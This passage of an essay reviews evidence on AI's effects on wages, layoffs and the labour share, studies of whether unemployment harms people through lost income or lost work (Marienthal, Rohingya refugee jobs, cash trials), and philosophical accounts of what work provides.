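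Automation could explain this fall, but so could other changes. When hiring is slow, for whatever reason, workers who are afraid to leave their jobs are in a weak position to ask for more money. Companies with little competition can raise prices faster than pay.

The AI investment boom could itself lower the labour share without replacing anyone, because it has brought large profits to industries with few employees. If workers receive $50 of an economy's $100 income, the labour share is 50 per cent. If chip companies then earn another $2 and pay 20 cents of it to their staff, the labour share falls to 49.2 per cent. That is also a drop of about 1.6 per cent, yet no worker has lost a job or taken a pay cut. We cannot tell from the aggregate figure which of these causes matters most.

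Studies that compare occupations have produced conflicting results. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in occupations where people use Claude heavily than in others, but they detected no effect on employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a combined $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

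The losses were largest among low-paid workers, and top earners had no significant loss. This is strange because AI mainly does professional work. Low wages rose unusually fast just after the pandemic and then slowed, so part of the result may not be due to AI. The payroll study found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, although among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Its data leave out bonuses, overtime and tips, which would be easier to cut than base pay.

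### When employers blame AI

Many companies that announced layoffs in 2026 gave AI as a reason. These statements are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because telling investors that AI has made the company more efficient sounds better than admitting that sales are poor or that managers hired too many people in 2021. Altman has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs.

The explanation that AI caused layoffs is also ambiguous. It could mean that software now does the workers' jobs, or that the company dismissed them to pay for data centres, even if no machine can do their work. SIEPR thinks some recent layoffs are of the second kind.

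Executives who deny that AI is replacing workers also have a stake in the debate. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on. He called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

Even honest announcements would give a poor picture, because companies announce layoffs but rarely announce decisions not to hire. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects were more visible in merged roles and in vacancies that firms chose not to fill. Official records are more useful than press releases. One study of unemployment insurance claims in California found some evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in AI-exposed work, so some companies' accounts may be accurate.

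### Are the layoffs waiting for a recession?

Goldman Sachs thinks the calm is temporary. In October 2026 its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 per cent. The bank's estimate of displacement in August 2025 was 6 to 7 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). For both estimates, the bank assumed that AI would eventually raise productivity by 15 per cent.

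In June Briggs estimated that about 15 million workers would be displaced over a decade, an average of 125,000 a month. If each of them took six months to find another job, about 750,000 extra people would be unemployed at any time, or 0.4 per cent of the labour force. This is close to the half-point rise in the unemployment rate that Goldman Sachs has forecast. But if half of the 15 million lost their jobs during a two-year recession, the extra unemployment would be about 1.1 per cent of the labour force if they still found work in six months, and probably more because jobs are harder to find in a recession.

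Briggs expects the job losses to be concentrated in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, was fairly stable while the economy was growing. It fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Managers can put off an unpleasant reorganisation in good times, but when sales fall they have to cut costs, and they then find that they can manage without some of their former employees.

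That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It covers only four recessions, and a pandemic caused one of them. Factories and offices also lay people off in recessions for reasons unrelated to automation. The failure of routine jobs to return is stronger evidence of automation than the layoffs themselves, though some of the factory jobs moved abroad.

The political writer Richard Hanania explains the lack of layoffs differently. He thinks managers keep people they do not need because they like having staff to boss around, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, and do not want to feel guilty about cutting jobs. He concludes that such habits put lasting limits on how efficient an economy can be. But managers can keep unneeded staff only while the firm is making money, so these habits might just delay layoffs until a recession. It is hard to tell which is true while the economy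 is growing.

This makes Goldman Sachs's view hard to test, because it predicts the low layoffs seen today. A recession would provide the best test. The view would be wrong if firms cut jobs in AI-exposed occupations no more than in similar occupations where AI is little used, or if they cut those jobs and then refilled them in the recovery. Large AI layoffs during an expansion would also show that firms had not been waiting for a recession.

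There may not be a recession for some years, and Goldman Sachs does not forecast one in its November outlook. The bank still expects AI displacement to have a larger effect after 2027, the year through which it expects the low-hire, low-fire job market to last. If the economy is still growing at the end of 2029, most firms use AI heavily, and employment in exposed occupations has kept pace with employment in others, Goldman Sachs should not be able to attribute the missing layoffs to the lack of a recession.

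## Is it the lost work or the lost income that harms people?

Most people who lose a job suffer for it, whether or not AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson, McAfee, Acemoglu and Johnson want to protect jobs because they think work itself is good for people. Post-work writers, and economists such as Korinek and Juelfs, want to replace the lost income because they think most people could do without a job if they had enough to live on. If the second view is right, a government could prevent most of the harm by sending people money. Otherwise, people would also need jobs, or something else that gives them what jobs do.

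Most Americans seem to agree with the defenders of work. In a US poll that Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) cite in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, 67 per cent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Chan and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, reviewed research on people who already live without paid work or could afford to, such as unemployed people, retirees and lottery winners. Unemployed people usually lose their work and their pay at the same time, so researchers need cases where only one changes to find out which loss does the harm.

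### What unemployment does

People who lose their jobs become less satisfied with their lives, and their mental health gets worse. Part of the gap between employed and unemployed people exists because people in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs. Studies of factory closures largely avoid this problem, since healthy workers lose their jobs too. In Denmark, workers' risk of dying was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs in a plant closure, and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. The absolute increase was small, because few people of working age die in any one year, but it occurred despite Denmark's strong welfare state.

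Unemployment lowers people's satisfaction with their lives as a whole much more than it lowers their everyday mood. Some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good on an average day as employed people do, because many people dislike working and those without a job have more time for things they enjoy. A study that measured only mood could therefore miss most of the harm.

Money clearly matters. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have better safety nets. Americans with savings coped better than those without. Unemployment harmed Americans' health less, and raised their risk of suicide less, in states with more generous benefits. But Chan and colleagues conclude that lost income does not explain all of the harm.

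### Jahoda and Marienthal

The best-known account of what a job provides besides income grew out of research in Marienthal, an Austrian town dominated by one factory. The factory shut down in the Great Depression, and most residents lost their jobs. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, published a study of the town in 1933. They classed its unemployed people as unbroken, resigned, desperate or apathetic. One woman told them that, "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

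Jahoda later developed this work into a general theory. Pay is the "manifest" benefit of a job, the one people work for. She thought a job also has five "latent" benefits, which people get without aiming for them: it structures the day, brings people into contact with others, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised status and keeps them active. Jahoda believed people have a deep need for all five, and that losing them is the main reason unemployment causes distress.

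The psychologist David Fryer replied in the 1980s that unemployment harms people mainly through poverty, because people without money cannot plan or control their lives. Poverty can also take away some of Jahoda's latent benefits. Someone who cannot afford a bus fare or a round of drinks sees fewer people. A survey of unemployed Australians gave each side some support. Money worries were the strongest predictor of how people felt, but status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, while social contact and activity did not.

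The Marienthal study could not show whether the lost work or the lost income harmed people. The residents had lost their wages along with their work, and the researchers had no comparison group, as Kasy and Lehner (2025) point out in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

### Paid work against equal cash

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated work from income in an experiment that they describe in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees who had fled from Myanmar to camps in Bangladesh, where refugees cannot legally take formal jobs. The researchers divided them at random into three groups for eight weeks:

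- The control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey.
- The cash group answered the same survey and received 450 taka a week, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume.
- The work group also received about 450 taka a week, but for doing a job.

The job was to walk around the neighbourhood four times a day and record on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. The researchers told workers that the information would help charities provide better services.

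At the end, the work group scored 0.21 units higher than the control group on an index of seven measures, including depression, stress and life satisfaction. The cash group scored only 0.06 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. People in the work group were also ten percentage points less likely than the control group to be depressed. They did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which makes it less likely that they were just trying to please the interviewers. Life satisfaction was an exception, because it rose in the cash group too.

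The researchers then offered the workers one more week of work, and about 70 per cent were willing to do it for nothing. Many of them still chose the unpaid work when they could instead have received 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings, for answering a survey. Hussam and colleagues give the share of workers who made this second choice as 55 per cent in the body of the paper and 66 per cent in its abstract.

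This is the best evidence that a job can benefit people in ways that the same amount of money does not. It gives less support to Jahoda's explanation. The researchers gave a random subset of workers a calendar of their working days, but this extra structure made no difference. People who had spent more of their day idle before the experiment did not benefit more from the job, and workers had only slightly more conversations than people in the cash group. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Among men, work raised this feeling and cash seemed to lower it, while both raised it among women. Of Jahoda's five benefits, status therefore fits the results best, though the researchers could not test most of the explanations directly.

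People in a rich country who had an income but no job would probably miss less than the experiment suggests. The refugees spent about eight hours a day on "leisure" such as napping or sitting idle, and they could not go to college, start a legal business or move elsewhere. Cash did not change that. Someone with a secure income in Vienna or Chicago would have many more ways to feel useful.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

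Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service guaranteed a job to everyone there who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but more worked for a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening and renovation, where they could also propose their own projects. One 60-year-old man had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years. The scheme gave him work documenting Marienthal's history with the local museum.

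Kasy and Lehner helped design the scheme so that they could test it. They paired the first 62 participants by characteristics such as age, education and time out of work, then randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021 they could compare the first group, who had jobs, with the second, who were still waiting.

The first group scored 0.675 and the second 0.568 on a 0-to-1 scale of the benefits of work. The scale is based on Jahoda's theory and covers money worries as well as her five latent benefits. The first group also had higher general well-being, but the researchers found no clear effect on anxiety or depression. A year later, participants still scored well above long-term unemployed people in similar towns, although only 30 per cent of those approached there answered the survey.

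The scheme does not separate work from income, because participants' average income rose from €888 to €1,280 a month. Kasy and Lehner think the extra money is unlikely to explain such large effects, since studies of cash payments usually find small ones. But their own figures show that money mattered:

| Part of the scale | Gain from starting early |
|---|---|
| Fewer money worries | 0.199 |
| Social recognition | 0.138 |
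| Activity | 0.111 |
| Social contact | 0.085 |
| Shared purpose | 0.063 |
| Time structure | 0.050 |

Relief from money worries accounts for nearly a third of the total gain. Without it, the average gain falls from 0.108 to 0.089, so most of the effect remains. The gains in contact, purpose and time structure could be due to chance, because only 43 people answered these questions. Recognition improved the most of the five latent benefits, which is consistent with the refugee experiment.

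Nobody who finished the preparatory training refused a job. But the organisers had fitted the jobs to each person's health, interests and available hours, and participants could refuse without losing their benefits. The results are therefore evidence about good jobs that people choose, and a government could not expect the same from making people sweep streets in return for their benefits.

The Civilian Conservation Corps, an older American programme that gave young men outdoor work during the Depression, had even longer-lasting effects. Participants lived about a year longer as a result, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. They also grew taller, which suggests that regular meals explain part of the benefit.

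### How few hours are enough?

The refugees worked only about seven and a half hours a week. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues found that British people also seem to benefit from jobs with very short hours. They used a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2009 and 2018, and compared each person's mental health in and out of work. They adjusted for household income, so extra money should not explain the results.

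The table shows how much people's scores improved on a 36-point scale of mental health. "Inactive" people are outside the labour force, for example because they are ill or caring for children. The study left out students and retired people.

| Before starting work | Job of up to 8 hours a week | Job of 36 to 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed men | 1.11 | 1.78 |
| Unemployed women | 0.93 | 1.16 |
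| Inactive men | 0.38 (could be chance) | 0.64 (could be chance) |
| Inactive women | 0.83 | 0.73 |

One day's work a week or less gave unemployed men about 60 per cent of the benefit of a full-time job, and unemployed women about 80 per cent. These shares are rough because few people have such short jobs, and the true gain for the men could be from about 0.2 to 2.0 points. Life satisfaction rose for men even in the shortest jobs, but for women it rose clearly only in jobs of 20 to 24 hours a week.

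The people in very short jobs may also be unusual. Many probably chose those hours because they suited them, and someone recovering from depression may take a small job because she already feels better. Kamerāde and colleagues found little sign that better mental health in one year led to longer hours the next, but people could still have recovered and then taken a job within the same year.

Still, the study undermines the argument that people need a forty-hour week for their own good. Among people who already had jobs, the researchers found no number of hours that was clearly best for mental health. By that measure, Keynes's fifteen-hour week would be long enough. The researchers conclude that if work runs short, sharing it out would be better than paying some people a basic income to do none.

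Trials of a four-day week show how people with full-time jobs fare when they work less for the same pay. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, which covered 2,896 employees of 141 organisations in six countries. The organisations first looked for ways to work more efficiently, then gave staff a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10, according to The Jerusalem Post.

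These organisations were already interested in a four-day week, as HealthDay notes, so they may have treated their staff better than most employers do. Employees also knew what the trial was for, and those who wanted to keep the extra day off had good reason to report that it was going well. New Atlas reports that all the companies in the comparison group were American. The trial is decent evidence that people can give up a fifth of their working time without missing it, but everyone in it kept a job and a full salary, so it doesn't show how people would fare without the other four-fifths.

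Outside a trial, shorter hours usually mean lower pay unless output per hour rises. A four-day week at the same weekly pay requires about 25 per cent more output per hour. Kamerāde and colleagues calculate that this increase would take nine years if productivity grew by 2.5 per cent a year and workers took all the gains as free time. At the American growth rate of the 2010s, it would take about twenty years.

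### Money for people who can still work

The research organisation OpenResearch ran the largest recent American cash trial, in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second and third, according to a passage from OpenResearch's report quoted by Futurism.

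This counts against the idea that money alone makes people lastingly happier. It doesn't show that money fails to make up for a lost job, because few recipients gave up work. University of Chicago Urban Labs reports that in the second and third years, recipients' employment rate was two percentage points lower than the comparison group's, and those with jobs worked 1.3 fewer hours a week. Most people can't live on $12,000 a year, and recipients knew the payments would end.

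The trial also began during the pandemic, when unemployment was very high. Many people in both groups found jobs over the next three years, as Scientific American points out in *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here’s How People Spend It*. Part of the improvement may therefore have faded because the comparison group's lives were getting better too.

Recipients of the basic income worked less but came to regard work as more important. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that they worked less because the money let them choose jobs that better suited their goals and families.

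Big lottery wins are a better test of whether people would stop working if they could. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, between 85 and 89 per cent of winners kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one American study, though a few huge jackpots can raise an average. Many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours.

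These results count against Korinek and Juelfs's view that most people would give up their jobs for less than their wages. The winners seem to have wanted to work less, but not to stop. They were also free to choose how much to work, unlike someone who loses a job to automation, and most of their friends presumably still had jobs.

### Retirement and the expectation to work

In large American surveys, more than 90 per cent of retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, which suggests that losing work is not harmful in itself. One study that followed people through retirement found that well-being hardly changed for about 70 per cent, dipped and then recovered for about 25 per cent, and improved for the other 5 per cent, many of whom had left stressful or unhappy jobs.

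Retirement can harm people too. Research comparing countries with different pension ages finds that retiring early speeds up the decline of memory and other mental abilities. But some of what a job provides is easy to replace. Older people who volunteer for only an hour or two a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied, though healthy people are also more likely to volunteer.

Choice explains part of the difference between retirees and unemployed people. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say that an employer, an illness or something else forced them to stop working. They are worse off than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for health and income. Similarly, a study found that mothers' well-being depended mainly on whether they were doing what they wanted. Those who stayed at home but wished they had a job did worst.

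The most revealing cases are people who are unemployed when they reach retirement age. A German study found that they became much more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed the age at which they could retire early. They had no more work than before and not much more money, but nobody expected them to be looking for a job any more.

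Some of the harm of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what other people expect, and neither money nor a pastime would remove it. Both sides in the dispute give this too little weight. The explanation fits the evidence from the refugee camp, where men traditionally support their families and cash without work seemed to make them feel less valuable at home. It also fits an analysis of 29 studies, which found that unemployment hurts people more in countries where the expectation to work is stronger. In Britain, unemployment hurts people less if their partner or many others in their region are also out of work.

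So if few people worked, being without a job might do much less harm. But none of these studies can show that, because all their subjects live in, or grew up in, societies that expect healthy adults to work. Retirement is only a partial test, because it is an accepted exception to this expectation.

Marienthal and the refugee camps, both described above, are also reasons for caution. Most people in Marienthal lost their jobs together, and having so many unemployed neighbours did not save them from despair. Joblessness was normal in the refugee camps too, yet work still helped. People in both places were poor and had not chosen to stop working, so their experience is a bad guide to a rich society that gives everyone a secure income. But it suggests that people can still feel expected to work after the jobs are gone, perhaps for as long as they remember having them.

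If AI takes some people's jobs while most people keep theirs, people will probably still be expected to work. The existing evidence then applies directly, so those who lose their jobs will need money, but many will feel that they have failed even if they receive it.

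## Why the conditions for flourishing are under-theorised

A government that expected paid work to run short would need to know both what people lose along with a job and what they should have instead. Several writers complain that hardly anyone has tried to work out the latter. They say that participants in the debate measure jobs, wages and output but seldom ask what a good life with less work would need, or which mix of work, income and free time would be best.

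Writers who consider the conditions for flourishing under-theorised blame different groups. Chan and colleagues say that economists who forecast AI's effects on jobs "rarely address the wellbeing consequences". They think policy writers rely too much on isolated examples, and that philosophers have useful concepts but seldom look at evidence about people who already live without jobs. In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, Susskind (2023) calls the relationship between work and meaning "underexplored", mainly addressing his fellow economists. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns say their own field, political philosophy, has paid the subject much less attention than social scientists have. In *Does work have a future?*, Deranty, Rhodes and Yeoman (2023) want people to discuss which futures they desire as well as which are likely.

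### Three accounts of a good life

To flourish is to live a life that goes well for oneself, but philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Suppose a clerk checks invoices and finds the work dull. Software takes over her job, and she keeps her full salary. Whether she is better off depends partly on which account of flourishing is right.

On one account, a life goes well if it feels good to the person living it. But that could mean daily mood or satisfaction with life as a whole, and the two often diverge in unemployment. Suppose the clerk used to spend eight hours at work feeling 4 out of 10 and her other eight waking hours feeling 7, an average of 5.5. If she now feels 6 all day, her average mood has improved. Her satisfaction with her life might still drop from 7 to 5 because she thinks a healthy adult ought to have a job.

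Feelings can also mislead, because people get used to bad conditions and come to expect little. This is one reason some philosophers prefer an objective list of things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, often including friendship, knowledge and achievement. The clerk's job gave her little chance to achieve anything, but she had colleagues and helped customers get their claims paid. On this view, she has probably gained if she now learns the cello and helps run a food bank, but has probably lost if she watches television alone all day, even if she loves it. On the first account, she would be doing well in front of the television. The obvious objection to the list is that the clerk may know better than a philosopher what is good for her.

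The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a third account, based on capabilities, the things a person is really able to do and be. The clerk has as much money as before and about forty more free hours a week, so she can do many things she couldn't before. On this account, it does not matter if she chooses to watch television. But if no employer will hire her again, she has lost the option of a job, and her other options are insecure if whoever pays her can stop. Similarly, Chan and colleagues write that people who depend on a spouse's income can find it harder to leave an unhappy relationship.

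| Account of flourishing | The clerk is better off if | She is worse off if |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure or satisfaction | Her days feel better and she is content with her life | She feels that she has failed |
| Objective list | She finds company, achievement and ways to help others | She enjoys herself but has none of these |
| Capabilities | She can do more than before, including work if she wants to | Nobody will hire her, or her income depends on someone's goodwill |

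The choice of account also affects policy. Under the third, a government might have reason to keep jobs open to people like the clerk even if few of them applied.

### Where the gap comes from

Jobs and incomes are easier to count than any of this. In the clerk's case, the insurance company processes as many invoices as before and her household has the same income, so the official figures for output and income would be the same whether she was thriving or miserable. The employment figures would record that she had no job in either case. Ober and Tasioulas complain in *Work, Play, Reality* that gross domestic product misses much of what people get from work, including achievement, friendship and self-esteem. The economist Robert Shiller, whom Susskind quotes, has said that his profession should care less about output than about "the meaning of life number", but nobody has such a number.

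Surveys help, but they can be hard to interpret. Researchers asked adults in seventeen rich countries what gave their lives meaning, and 25 per cent mentioned their job or career. In twelve countries, work was among the three most common answers. Susskind points out that this could suggest either that work matters to a great many people or that three-quarters of respondents do not think of it first. The question was open-ended, so people who talked about their children may also have valued their jobs.

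Economists have had another reason to overlook the question. In the textbook model of how much people work, a person's well-being rises with income and free time, and work is only what she gives up free time to do. The clerk keeps her income and gains free time, so in this model she must be better off, whatever she does all day. Susskind cites a review that found only two economics papers calling for meaningful work to be part of the standard model.

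In public, though, Acemoglu and other leading economists now defend work as good for people, and Autor has called idleness "a terrible thing". Spencer observes that economists who saw work as a burden looked forward to a future of leisure, while those who see it as a benefit want people to stay in jobs. If work is good for people in general, the clerk must be worse off without her job, again whatever it was like. Acemoglu is more careful. He defends good jobs, by which he means well-paid, stable ones that also give people a purpose. If the clerk's job was not a good one, his argument gives her little reason to want it back.

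Susskind thinks the evidence shows at most that work can give people meaning, not that they need work to find it. Attitudes to work have also changed a great deal. A law in ancient Thebes barred people from public office unless they had stayed out of trade for ten years. The best-known Greek philosophers thought manual work made people unfit to be citizens, so they would have found it odd to recommend a job as a source of dignity.

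### Can the state stay neutral?

Governments have a more principled reason for saying little about the good life. Many liberals believe that the state should be neutral and let people decide for themselves how to live. Susskind distinguishes strong neutrality, which requires policies to help and hinder different ways of life equally, from weak neutrality, which requires only that governments do not adopt a policy in order to favour one of them. Pension systems breach strong neutrality because they encourage people to take much of their leisure at the end of their lives. They probably do not breach weak neutrality, because governments meant them to give retired people an income, not to promote leisure in old age.

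Susskind argues that even weak neutrality will become impossible if machines leave too little work for everyone. A government that guaranteed jobs would favour work over other ways of spending time. If it only paid people an income, it would favour family life, politics and hobbies. Doing nothing would not help, since people who wanted to work would still be unable to. He concludes that a complete case for a basic income or a job guarantee requires some view of what a meaningful life is.

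He is right that any of these policies would help some people more than others, but that breaches only strong neutrality. A government could let each person choose between a job and an income, and defend this by saying that people want different things. But it would still have to decide what counts as a job and how much more to pay those who took one. If the income without a job were £15,000 a year and the job paid £16,000, mainly people who wanted to work would take it. At £30,000, many others would too. It is hard to see how officials could settle these details without judging what work is worth to people.

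Neutrality is also no reason for researchers to stay silent. An economist can report which people would miss their work, and why, without telling anyone how to live.

### The goods a job supplies

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog give the most careful list of what jobs offer besides pay. The four goods are excellence (developing a skill and using it well), social contribution (doing something useful to society), community (doing things with people who treat one another more or less as equals) and recognition (the respect of others). The list overlaps with Jahoda's latent benefits, but it adds excellence and leaves out a structured day.

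A job can provide some of these goods without the others. Gheaus and Herzog give the example of a lonely gravedigger, who knows that her work is useful but has no colleagues, no recognition and no sense of doing anything excellent. The young Karl Marx was developing his ideas with great skill, but he was lonely, little known and unsure whether he would ever be of use to anyone. Saying that "work gives people meaning" obscures these differences, which matter because the gravedigger and Marx would need different things if they lost their work.

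Gheaus and Herzog argue that a society treats workers unjustly if it prevents them from having goods that many people want and that money cannot buy. For example, a bonus doesn't make up for a job that leaves someone no chance to develop a skill, either at work or in the rest of the day. More controversially, they claim that as long as most people must spend most of their time at work, the chance to have these goods within a job should be fairly distributed.

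A defender of free markets might answer that workers can already choose between higher pay and better conditions. If one warehouse pays £30,000 for solitary night shifts and another pays £27,000 for friendly daytime work, people who value company can give up £3,000 to get it. Gheaus and Herzog reply that the worst-paid jobs are often also dull, lonely and poorly regarded. A worker with a mortgage and children may be unable to risk moving even if a better job exists. This reply is convincing when applied to people with few skills or little savings, but less so for an engineer with several offers.

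They also defend their view against the charge that it violates neutrality. They admit to a mild perfectionism, meaning they think these goods really improve people's lives, at least for those who want them. They say present labour laws are not neutral in effect either, because those laws suit people who care mainly about money and have nobody to look after.

Their argument is strongest for a society much like today's. They acknowledge that shorter hours or a basic income would weaken the case for distributing these goods through jobs, because people could then look for them elsewhere. The list would still be useful as a description of what people would be looking for, but it doesn't show whether they would find it.

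### Can people find these goods elsewhere?

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think people could mostly flourish without work. They imagine a distant future in which machines do nearly all useful work, paid and unpaid, and everyone has an income. They consider five benefits of work: income, excellence, community, meaning and social contribution. They argue that people get the first four from jobs only because they spend so much time there. An athlete could still train to the limit of her ability even if spectators preferred to watch robots. People could find community in a church or a hobby club, and meaning in politics, art or religion.

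This plausibly could happen, but it is less convincing that it will, because free time does not guarantee that people will use it in these ways. The unemployed of Marienthal had a great deal of free time and borrowed fewer library books than when they had work, though they were also poor.

Danaher is more worried, even though he opposes work. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), he argued that there are good reasons to welcome the end of work, but that the technology that ends it could also damage people's lives outside the economy. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), he does not deny that many people enjoy their jobs, but he objects to the system those jobs belong to. Each person has good reason to do what it takes to stay employable, but when everyone does so, work takes over more and more of their lives. An employee who answers email at night may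 get ahead, but if all her colleagues do the same, nobody gains an advantage and they all lose their evenings.

Danaher worries that machines able to end work would take over not only the tasks people dislike but also scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which many people find deeply meaningful. In 2017 he thought people might avoid this by using technology to enhance their own abilities. He later gave up this answer, partly because the necessary technology might not arrive in time, and partly because people who kept up with the machines might end up back in the world of work he wanted them to escape.

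His fear seems right for some pursuits but not for others. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, and people still enjoy playing it. But if a machine finds the cure that a researcher has spent years looking for, she can repeat the search for her own satisfaction, but no patient will need her to. So automation mainly threatens pursuits that people value because others need the result.

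Althorpe and Finneron-Burns reach a similar conclusion about social contribution, the one benefit of work they think people could not find elsewhere. If robots can build a house for anyone who needs one, friends who build a house for fun aren't meeting anyone's need for shelter. Their conclusion follows partly from their definition of work as activity that is useful to others, since on that definition a world with hardly any work must also have hardly any contribution.

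They suggest, however, that people might not miss it. At present we depend on one another's work, so it is reasonable to respect people for doing their share. If machines did nearly everything, people might base their self-respect on something else. That may be true after several generations, but it offers little comfort during the transition. If machines do half of the work, people will still depend on whoever does the other half, and those without a job will have good reason to feel that they are not contributing.

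### Games and achievement

Danaher later argues that people should turn to games. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, agree to hit a ball into a hole with a club from far away, although carrying it there would be easier. Danaher adds that the result of a game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose. Players can still gain skill, friendship and joy from the game.

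Danaher's main argument is about craft. A master furniture maker flourishes by becoming very good at something, and having to earn a living often gets in the way. She may have to use cheaper wood or work faster than she would like. Without that pressure, she could make each table as well as she could. Danaher thinks her craft is already close to being a game, since factories make tables more cheaply.

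Ober and Tasioulas do not think games can replace what people achieve at work. They define achievement as using one's abilities to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end. Nurses, plumbers and farmers work toward such ends, but getting a ball into a hole is worth nothing in itself. They also say the main value of most games is play. When factory workers kick a ball around at lunch, they want to have fun rather than achieve anything.

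The point about play is true of the lunchtime football but not of someone who trains for years to run a marathon. The point about worthwhile ends is more serious, though it may concern contribution more than achievement. Suppose a nurse notices that a patient has received the wrong drug and saves his life by removing a drip. This takes her a few seconds and no great skill, so it is a smaller achievement than a difficult win at chess, but it matters far more because the patient needed her. Danaher can plausibly say that games would provide the chess player's kind of satisfaction, but they could not provide the nurse's.

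Games would therefore be a poor replacement for nursing but possibly a good one for checking invoices. A clerk might achieve more in a year of chess than in ten years at her desk. Ober and Tasioulas take their examples from jobs with an obvious purpose, and they accept that pointless office jobs leave many people unfulfilled.

Other activities fall between work and games. If the furniture maker gives a table to a neighbour who prefers it to a factory-made one, she has made something useful, even though the neighbour would have had a table anyway.

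Danaher also replies that people may have a duty to step aside. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving for pleasure on a public road. It would also be wrong for a surgeon to keep operating because she enjoys it if a machine would do it better. This is hard to dispute, since a patient's life matters more than a surgeon's sense of purpose. But this only gives her a reason to accept the loss. It doesn't show that games would make up for it.

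### Sharing the work that remains

Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect one kind of work, caring for children and the old, to survive automation. They argue that machines may learn to feed and wash people, but that children and the old also need someone who really cares about them, and a machine feels nothing. Physical and emotional care are also hard to separate. For example, a parent who drives a child to practice also talks with the child on the way.

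Women do most of this work now, and Althorpe and Finneron-Burns doubit that more free time would change that by itself. They cite Australian figures showing that in families where the father stays at home and the mother is the only earner, fathers do 19 hours of childcare a week and mothers do 21. If women went on providing the care while men enjoyed their leisure, the men would be taking advantage of them. Korinek and Juelfs's proposal to let the least productive people stop working first does not address this problem.

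The same figures give more reason for hope than Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest. In families where both parents have jobs, fathers do 12 hours of childcare and mothers 23. Fathers at home do seven hours more than employed fathers, and the gap between the parents is two hours instead of eleven. These are different families, and fathers who stay at home may have wanted more time with their children. Still, the comparison suggests that having time makes a considerable difference.

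Althorpe and Finneron-Burns propose that the state could require everyone to do a fair share of care, either in their own family or for strangers. They concede that some people would be bad at it. This is a bigger problem for them than for most supporters of compulsory service, because they reject robots on the grounds that good care requires real feeling, which a resentful conscript would not provide either. Compulsion might work better for tasks such as cooking and cleaning, which would leave willing carers more time to keep people company.

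### How fair is the charge?

The charge fits most forecasting well. Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent estimate doesn't show whether people's lives would be better or worse, and neither do the scenarios that Korinek, McCrory and their colleagues modelled. Forecasters can reasonably leave that question to others as long as someone takes it up, but policy writers often go straight from the number of lost jobs to a preferred remedy.

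There are exceptions in economics. Korinek and Juelfs do say which mix of work and leisure would be best, though their answer assumes that people can weigh free time against goods. Researchers who study happiness have measured the effects of unemployment for decades.

Philosophers have produced several theories of what work is good for. Susskind claims they have written little, but he supports this with two remarks from 2012, and Gheaus and Herzog, Danaher, and Althorpe and Finneron-Burns have all published since then. He also mentions earlier work, including Hannah Arendt's in the 1950s and Jon Elster's and Richard Arneson's in the 1980s. Philosophers have done much less to establish how much people need of each good that work provides, and Chan and colleagues are right that they seldom test their claims on people who live without jobs.

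### What a usable theory would have to state

To guide a decision, a theory would first have to name the goods that matter and explain how to compare them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes minimum levels for some goods, because a large gain in one may not make up for a severe loss in another. The table applies this idea to the clerk, using invented scores out of 10 and a minimum of 3 for each good.

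| | Old full-time job | No job, full income | Two-day job, full income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 6 | 6 |
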